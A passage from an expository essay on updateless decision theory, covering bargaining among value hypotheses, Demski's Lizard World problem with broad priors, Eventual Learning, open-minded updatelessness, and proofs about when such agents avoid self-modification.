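This compromise illustrates another of jessicata's criticisms from 2018: we can describe the outcome of a Nash bargain as maximising a weighted sum of utilities only once we know that outcome. The fair prior for the 16% compromise gives rainbows 0.75. By that prior, resources in rainbow-world are worth the same whether the machine spends them on rainbows (0.75 × 100) or on puppies (0.25 × 300). Any other division of them would do just as well, so the machine can't get the 16% figure from the prior and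 has to solve the bargaining problem first. Demski said he basically agreed with the criticism.

### Are rainbows simply the right answer?

cousin_it denied that there was anything to fix in the second table. If both hypotheses really are indifferent to which universe the humans are in, there is no point in finding out which it is. The machine should make rainbows because they are cheaper.

He suspected that the result looks wrong to us because people don't have the values the example gives them. In his view, people want to follow a good process that they expect will tell them whether to prefer puppies or rainbows, and are not assigning probabilities to some ideal right answer. A machine built to respect this would follow the process too, and it would respond to evidence without bargaining.

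Demski replied that the even odds could mean two things. If a half-and-half mixture is the best description of what we want, the machine should indeed make rainbows. But if the odds describe our uncertainty about our true values, it is best for us that the machine maximise those values, whichever they are. If humans in fact love puppies, a universe of rainbows would be an avoidable catastrophe. cousin_it asked whether this distinction still held if both hypotheses were nosy.

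Demski compared his approach to frequentist statistics, in which one looks for a method whose guarantees hold whatever the true value of an unknown quantity is. He argued that we know his policy is better by our true values even though we don't know what they are. By his own numbers, this doesn't hold when the alternative is always making rainbows. If humans value rainbows in both worlds, always making rainbows is worth 200 to them and his policy is worth 100. His policy is better only if they value puppies, in which case it is worth 90 and always making rainbows is worth nothing.

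He can guarantee that humans do no worse by their true values than they would with an updateful machine. Like insurance, the policy gives up 5 points on average to remove the risk of getting nothing. Someone might choose it because she refuses to put a probability on her own values and judges each policy by its worst case. Demski mentions that such reasoning could justify his conclusion, though it wasn't his argument. In an earlier draft included with his reply, he seemed to accept that tying the machine's values to ours is worthwhile only if our values are not nosy.

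The bargain described above raises the same difficulty. If the machine is in rainbow-world, the humans love rainbows but get 300 puppies. They gain only if they care about the 300 rainbows in a world that doesn't exist. If the hypothesis is right that they love rainbows but wrong that they care about rainbows in other worlds, the machine has made them worse off than an updateful machine would have.

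### Hypotheses that can block every bargain

It seems sensible to include a further hypothesis, on which humans love rainbows but care only about their own world. Including it creates a problem for the product rule. The fallback already makes rainbows in that world, which is the best possible outcome by this hypothesis, so no policy can produce a gain above zero. Since the agent multiplies the gains together, the product is zero even for an exchange between puppy-lovers and nosy rainbow-lovers that takes place in other worlds and makes the outcome no worse by this hypothesis.

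Demski describes the same failure for a pair of exactly opposed hypotheses, where one gives a point for every cat in any world and the other takes a point away. Any policy that changes the number of cats is worse under one of them, and any policy that leaves the number alone yields a gain of zero under both. The product is then zero for every permitted policy, so the agent sees no advantage in exchanging puppies for rainbows. In reply to a reader, Demski confirmed that one such pair is enough to cause this failure, so the agent would do better to ignore the pair. He thinks the rule can probably be improved, and an obvious way is to multiply only the gains that can be positive, while requiring that the other gains not be negative.

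This repair fails if the prior is broad enough to contain the exact opposite of every utility function, because then no policy can be better than the fallback under one hypothesis without being worse under another. Demski expects this to be common when machine learning supplies the hypotheses. He suggests looking instead for policies that are Pareto-optimal for a "winning coalition" of hypotheses that very probably includes human values. He doesn't say how to choose the coalition, which would require someone to decide which hypotheses to leave out before knowing which was right.

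### Moral theories as bargainers

A similar problem in philosophy is how a person should act when she is unsure which moral theory is correct. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, explore treating the theories as parties to a bargain. They use the weighted version of Nash's rule, with the person's degree of belief in each theory as the exponent. The main alternative they consider is maximising expected choiceworthiness, where each theory is used to score each option and the scores are averaged, much as an ordinary updateless agent does with its hypotheses.

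Averaging requires a common scale, but nothing about loving puppies or loving rainbows determines how many rainbows for one kind of human are worth one puppy for the other. If we doubled the puppy scores in Demski's second table, always making puppies would be worth 180 and become the best policy. The bargaining machine would still follow the evidence, because rescaling one hypothesis's scores doesn't change which policy has the largest product.

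The bargaining approach needs a fallback instead, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find no obvious one for moral theories. They consider the worst available result for each theory, doing nothing, and following a theory picked at random according to its probability. Demski mentions the random choice, with the probabilities updated on the evidence, as an alternative to his own fallback. His agent has a more natural starting point than a person who is unsure about morality, because it expects an observation to settle the question.

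Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's strongest objections also apply to his proposal. One concerns how much the agent decides at once. In one example, Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give money to prevent human extinction or to help homeless people. She gives equal credence to a utilitarian theory and a common-sense theory.

| Choice | Utilitarian score | Common-sense score |
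|---|---|---|
| kill one, prevent extinction | 10 | −10 |
| let two die, prevent extinction | 9 | 9 |
| kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny treats this as one decision, she lets two die and gives the money to prevent extinction, an outcome worth 9 on each theory. If she bargains over the two questions separately, the theories conflict on each, so under the rule she tosses a fair coin both times. The average result is then worth 0 on each theory. An updateless agent avoids this in principle because it chooses a whole policy at once. But a real agent would have to break up the problem, since the number of policies grows too fast for it to consider them all, and its choices could then depend on how it divided it up.

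Another objection concerns the kind of caution that the bargaining rule recommends. Many people who are torn between giving to the poor and giving to animals want to split their money. The rule can support a split, but it ranks a coin toss that sends all the money to one cause equally high, which people who want to split usually don't. This happens because the ranking depends only on the average result under each hypothesis, not on how the agent produces that average. For the same reason, following the evidence ties with tossing a coin for both worlds in Demski's symmetric case.

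Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that averaging is better. They think the best objection is that averaging can let a very improbable theory determine the choice if the stakes are high enough according to that theory. Suppose the prior gives a one-in-a-million probability that humans value rainbows in every world at a billion points per universe. Weighted by that probability, rainbows in puppy-world are worth 1,000 points, far more than the puppies, so an ordinary updateless machine makes rainbows there even if it clearly sees that humans love puppies. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find the bargaining rule somewhat less vulnerable to this problem, but an improbable theory can still determine the choice if the fallback is very bad according to the theory that the person mostly believes. Demski's updateful fallback reduces this danger because the machine already makes puppies in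 the world where it sees that humans love them, and no bargain can leave the puppy-lovers worse off than this fallback according to the hypothesis that describes them.

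## Lizard World: a broad prior that blocks learning

An updateless agent can disregard what it sees even if it has no doubts about its own values. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) describes an agent that lives on Earth but whose prior gave some weight to its being in Lizard World instead. The lizards value updateful behaviour for its own sake. They reward the agent richly if its policy, including what it would do on Earth, is the one an updateful agent would follow. They have to exempt their own offer from this rule, because the offer is a counterfactual mugging, in which the agent gives something up on Earth and is rewarded in Lizard World.

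Suppose Omega now asks the agent on Earth for $100 because a coin landed tails. The policy of paying is worth $4,950 on Earth. Let q be the prior weight of Lizard World and L the lizards' reward. Refusing is worth qL and paying is worth (1 − q) · 4,950, so the agent refuses when

qL > (1 − q) · 4,950.

| Weight of Lizard World | The agent refuses Omega if the reward is above |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | $4,950 |
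| 0.01 | about $490,000 |
| 0.001 | about $4.95 million |

The agent may have lived on Earth for forty years without seeing a lizard. It knows that it isn't in Lizard World, but q keeps its original value.

Other imaginary creatures could reward other behaviour. Suppose the woman with the barometer gives a weight of 0.001 to a world whose inhabitants reward anyone who would never carry an umbrella on Earth. On Earth, her best policy is worth 7.4 points and never carrying an umbrella is worth 6.0. If the reward exceeds about 1,400 points, she leaves the umbrella at home after a low reading, although she knows the chance of rain is three in four.

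### Why the prior has to be broad

When people say that an updateless agent pays Omega, they usually assume that its prior matches the probabilities in the story. Demski questions where such a convenient prior would come from. A more realistic agent starts out knowing little and gathers enough evidence to be confident that it is facing Omega. To do this it needs a broad prior, such as Solomonoff's, because it can never learn that it is in a world to which its prior gave no weight. But a broad prior also gives weight to many worlds like the lizards'. To conclude that the agent pays, we have to assume that none of them matters enough to change its answer, and Demski finds this implausible.

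A broad prior does not by itself stop an updateless agent from learning. Demski and colleagues describe a mugging with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely. Omega first tosses the coin several times while the agent watches. It then tosses the coin once more, asks for $10 if it lands heads, and gives $100 on tails to an agent that would have paid.

In one version, Omega predicts what the agent would have done after the same demonstration. The agent estimates the coin's bias from the tosses it saw and pays if its estimated probability of heads is below 10/11. After ten heads in a row, its estimate is 11/12, so it refuses. In the other version, Omega rewards the agent with a probability equal to its chance of paying, averaged over every demonstration it might have seen. Paying after ten heads raises the agent's reward after other demonstrations too, so it ignores the tosses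 and always pays. The lizards have the same effect as this second Omega, because their reward depends on what the agent does after evidence it would never see in their world.

### Gods and lizards

Wei Dai replied to Demski that updateful agents have a similar problem. Such an agent might think that a God who never otherwise intervenes will probably reward it after death for not eating apples, and so never eat them.

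Demski agreed that this was important, but thinks updateless agents are worse off because they face both problems and the lizards are harder to deal with. A world with the apple-hating God looks like ours, so an updateful agent can't rule it out by looking around. It can still adjust the probability of each hypothesis about such a God based on how well that hypothesis predicts the evidence. People can also correct its estimates of how good various actions are. Neither remedy helps with Lizard World, because neither changes the prior weight an updateless agent uses.

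A prior that favours simple worlds would give contrived gods little weight from the start. Demski doubts that it would lower the weight of Lizard World as much. If the lizards reward updateful behaviour on many planets, a description of their world doesn't need to single out Earth, so it may be fairly short. A limit on utility would help somewhat. If no reward could be worth more than $1 million to the agent, Lizard World would need a weight of about 0.5% to make the agent refuse Omega. Lizards who spread a limited reward over behaviour on many planets would also have less to offer for behaviour on Earth. But they might give the whole reward only to agents who would be updateful everywhere, and many unlikely worlds could together reach the required weight.

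### Two conditions for learning

Demski proposes two conditions that an agent might have to meet to count as learning. Let P₀ be the agent's original prior and Pₙ the beliefs it would have after updating on its first n weeks of observations.

An agent satisfies *Learning-UDT* if, for every n, there is a time after which all its decisions are the best ones according to Pₙ. This includes the original prior, P₀, so an agent can satisfy the condition only if the same decisions are eventually best under both its prior and its later beliefs.

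An agent satisfies *Eventual Learning* if, at each time t, it makes the updateless choice using P_f(t) as its prior, where f(t) grows without limit. Its choices no longer have to follow its original prior. Eventual Learning therefore changes how an updateless agent decides, rather than restricting which priors it can have, as Learning-UDT does. Demski notes that an agent satisfies Learning-UDT if it satisfies Eventual Learning and also keeps following its original prior.

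Suppose Omega repeats the mugging every week with the same coin. An agent that satisfies Eventual Learning, with f(t) equal to t/10 rounded down, learns in week 1 that the coin landed tails. It uses P₀ for nine weeks and pays each time. In week 10 it switches to P₁, which takes account of the coin, so it stops paying. If Omega instead tosses a new coin every week, the agent keeps paying, because the beliefs it uses are always older than the latest toss. With f(t) equal to t, the agent would be fully updateful and would refuse to pay even with a new coin every week. The definition allows this, but Demski has slower learning in mind.

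In the single-coin version, no agent whose prior gives the coin even odds can satisfy Learning-UDT, because it should pay every week under P₀ but never pay again under P₁. A prior that satisfied the condition would have to exclude this kind of endless dependence between worlds and any possibility of the lizards permanently determining what the agent does on Earth.

It is still an open problem whether a prior can do this and be rich enough to learn about many situations, including ordinary counterfactual muggings, though Demski thinks Appel has made some progress. He compares a limit on how much one world can depend on another to learning theory's assumption that the environment contains no deadly traps, which nobody believes of the real world either. He also suggests that an agent with limited computing power may satisfy such a limit automatically, because it can believe in only finitely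 many dependencies at a time.

Demski uses Eventual Learning to show that people who apply updateless decision theory to a puzzle assume the agent has learned which puzzle it faces, even though the agent's decision rule may prevent it from acting on that knowledge. He doesn't claim that a rational agent must satisfy Eventual Learning.

### Would a sensible prior be enough?

One reader doubted that the lizards would have a systematic effect, because worlds that reward paying Omega might cancel them out, as with No-mega. But the larger the rewards, the more closely the weights of these worlds have to match. Suppose Lizard World has a weight of 0.001 and a reward of $10 million, which adds $10,000 to the value of refusing. A world of anti-lizards that gives the same reward for paying, with a weight of 0.0009, adds $9,000 to the value of paying. The difference of $1,000 is less than the roughly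 $4,940 that Omega's game adds to the value of paying, so the agent pays. If both rewards were $10 billion, the difference would be $1 million, and the agent would refuse.

Demski admitted that he had overstated his case, but he doesn't expect everything to cancel out. He thinks that unless someone designs the prior to avoid the problem, worlds the agent has ruled out will in many situations influence it more than what it knows about its own world.

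Dai expected a reasonable prior to give such creatures little weight. He regards finding such a prior as a task for philosophy and doesn't think the difficulty has much to do with learning. Demski agreed that the two were closely related. As the table shows, though, a small weight is not enough, because the prior also has to keep the rewards from growing faster than the weights shrink.

An imaginary critic in Demski's post says that an updateless agent departs from the best play in its own world only when it has a good reason, and that Eventual Learning would make it ignore good reasons. Demski answers that the agent has a reason according to its prior, but that the reason is good only if the prior deserves trust. Puzzles about Omega stipulate that the prior is trustworthy.

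He then supposes that we know the right utility function, can build a working updateless machine, and only have to choose its prior. The critic would give it our own prior, because a broader one would make the machine give things up for worlds we don't believe in, while a better-informed one might make it refuse trades we would endorse. But nobody can write down our prior. Suppose we had narrowed it to two candidates, and the machine could find out which was correct. If giving each candidate even odds forever would lead to what we consider a catastrophe, we would want the machine to update on what it found. Demski argues that we are in the same position, since we are still working out which prior to use.

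cousin_it questioned whether such cases require updating at all. In his example, one envelope contains $100 and the other costs $10,000 to open, and only a long computation can show which is which. Opening one at random is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10,000 = −$4,950. But an updateless machine can choose to run the computation first, as with the bookmaker's question about π, and then open the right envelope for $100. Demski replied that the policy works here because neither hypothesis depends on what the machine does in the other's world. With nosy hypotheses the machine may not follow the evidence, which is the problem he later tried to solve by bargaining in *Geometric UDT*.

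### Soto's trade-off

Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on updatelessness about logic, thinks no general rule can tell an agent which facts it is safe to update on. An agent that lets its action depend on a fact can use that fact, but other agents may be able to exploit the dependence. This applies even to facts about which prior the agent endorses, since somebody could punish agents that revise their priors.

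He illustrates the trade-off with Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver who watches her opponent and responds will never crash, but an opponent who knows this will keep driving and win. A driver who commits to driving on, whatever she sees, beats a cautious opponent but crashes into one who has made the same commitment. Each driver therefore has a reason to commit before she learns anything, and even to avoid thinking much about her opponent, because she might work out something that would make her give way. Two updateless agents can crash because each trusted a prior that the other would probably swerve.

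Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent has no need to avoid information, because it can learn anything and still respond as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said that the agent still has to use its prior to decide whether its actions should depend on what it learns. The barometer's owner would want her action to depend on the reading, while a driver in Chicken might not want hers to depend on what her opponent does. Agents with different priors will disagree about which information their actions should depend on.

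Demski thinks an agent can get some of both benefits by paying Omega a limited number of times or on a fraction of its visits. Soto replied that each individual payment still requires the agent to choose one benefit or the other. These claims are compatible. By its original prior, the agent that paid for nine weeks and then stopped gained something by paying and lost something by stopping, but by its later beliefs it wasted $900. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* uses updateless decision theory as a case study to argue that consistency as a standard for rational agents can conflict with learning at the extremes. Soto would rather investigate which updates are safe for people like us in our actual environment.

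### Thinking of a new possibility

An agent may also commit to a plan before it has thought of some relevant possibility. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin distinguish two ways it can respond when it later thinks of that possibility. A closed-minded agent keeps to its plan. An open-minded agent works out what prior, with the new possibility included, it now thinks it should have started with. It then follows the policy that is best by that prior among those consistent with its past actions. This differs from ordinary updating because the agent doesn't condition on what it has observed since the start.

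In their version of Chicken, Alice faces a driver who predicts her policy and moves first. She gets 0 if only he swerves, −1 if only she swerves, and −10 if they crash. She plans to drive on whatever he does, expecting him to foresee this and swerve. But he drives on, and she considers that he might be a reckless driver who never swerves.

Let c be the weight she now thinks her prior should have given to reckless drivers. Driving on regardless is worth −10c, since an ordinary driver would have swerved. Planning to swerve if he drives on is worth −1, since both kinds of driver would then drive on. An open-minded Alice therefore swerves if c is above 1/10. If c is 1/2, for example, driving on is worth −5.

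An ordinary driver can exploit Alice's open-mindedness. If he foresees that she will swerve once she thinks of reckless drivers, he drives on to make her think of them. Alice then gets −1, where a closed-minded agent would have got 0 against him. But a closed-minded agent crashes into the reckless driver. Macé and colleagues show that, in general, no agent can both follow the policy that is best by its revised prior and be safe from this kind of exploitation. They consider an agent that revises its plan only when nobody could exploit the revision, but prefer one that always revises and accepts sometimes being exploited.

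This kind of revision could remove the lizards from the prior or add them to it. An agent that decided on reflection that its prior should never have given them weight would stop acting for their reward. But an agent that had never thought of lizards might read Demski's post, give them a weight, and begin to refuse Omega. Forty years without seeing a lizard wouldn't affect that weight, because the agent has to set it as if those years hadn't happened. Demski's Eventual Learning goes further by letting ordinary evidence gradually change the prior.

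### Would an updateless agent keep its own decision rule?

An agent that changes its prior may wish it had prevented the change. According to Macé and colleagues, an open-minded agent would want to become closed-minded only under certain conditions. Staying open-minded might take more computation, or the agent might expect to acquire beliefs or preferences it now rejects. Other agents might also treat a closed-minded agent differently, for instance because its fixed policy is easier to predict and so makes a more effective commitment.

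An advantage often claimed for updateless decision theory is that agents who follow it would not want to rewrite themselves. But Demski suspected in 2024 that an agent with a broad prior might do so out of sheer ignorance. The proofs he and his colleagues sketched in 2025 cover only agents that meet certain conditions.

The proofs compare self-modifying actions, which force the agent to act in a certain way later, with sham versions that look the same from outside but change nothing. A robot might rewire itself with a soldering iron or only pretend to. For UDT 1.1, which chooses a whole policy at once, Demski and colleagues assume that a policy's value depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. For every policy that includes self-modification, an equally good policy without it produces the same behaviour, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find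 this result unsatisfying because the agent makes all its decisions in a single calculation and never has to trust a later decision that it can't yet predict.

UDT 1.0 chooses one action at a time, so it has to trust later decisions. An initial proof for this version assumes that if another policy is at least as good overall, the agent also considers each of that policy's actions at least as good as its own. This rules out the cases where UDT 1.0 fails to coordinate with itself, but Demski and colleagues call it a "bold and unjustifiable assumption". Another proof replaces this assumption with five others.

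| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limited self-modification | a self-modifying action changes only one other entry of the policy and can't force further self-modification |
| Fine-grained fairness | forcing a later action is worth the same as doing the sham version and taking that later action anyway |
| Faith in joint argmax | the agent expects its best later choice, whatever it turns out to be, to be worth at least as much as if it already knew what to choose |
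| Action coordination | the later action that looks best by itself is also part of the best combination with a present action |
| Knowledge of decision procedure | the agent knows that it will decide by UDT 1.0, though not what it will decide |

Fairness implies that forcing a later action is no better than the best combination of an ordinary present action and a later one. The agent expects its later choice to do as well as that combination, and it knows it will make that choice by the same rule, so it gains nothing by forcing the later action. Demski and colleagues acknowledge that the third assumption is strong. It is like knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They also call the limits on self-modification severe.

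In these theorems, an action is good or bad according to the agent's own prior. An agent that refuses Omega for the sake of the lizards could therefore satisfy them, as long as the lizards reward what it does and not how it decides. It would see no reason to change its rule, however poor its prior was.

The fairness assumption also rules out a counterexample raised in the discussion of Demski's 2024 post. It is based on an argument in Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*. Alice and Bob each appoint an agent, and each agent can pay $1 to send $10 to the other side. Nobody can observe or predict anyone else's choice. Alice can appoint either an updateless agent or one that never pays, and she thinks Bob is equally likely to appoint either kind.

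Two updateless agents would almost certainly act alike. Alice's would therefore pay, because it expects −1 + 0.5 × 10 = $4 from paying and about $0 from not paying. But Alice believes that her choice of agent is no evidence about what Bob or his agent will do. She expects Bob's agent to pay half the time whichever agent she appoints, so she appoints one that never pays, which is worth $5 to her, rather than an updateless one, which is worth $4.

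Alice follows evidential decision theory, but the commenter who raised the case thought an updateless agent would distrust its later self for the same reason. If Alice forces her agent to refuse, she expects $5. If an updateless agent refuses by choice, she should expect about $0, because Bob's updateless agent would refuse too. Fine-grained fairness requires these two expected values to be equal.

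Demski replied that any such theorem needs assumptions, and that it seemed reasonable to assume that forcing an action is evidence of the same things as taking it later. The commenter thought this was a strong assumption. A person's choice to program an artificial intelligence to take some action is probably evidence mainly about what other evolved creatures do, while a superintelligence's choice to take the same action a thousand years later is probably evidence mainly about what other superintelligences do. Demski regards the assumption as a way to check that the theory behaves well in favourable conditions. He thinks it quite plausible that the theory needs to be generalised, but expects that even the general version would have to rule out this counterexample by assumption.
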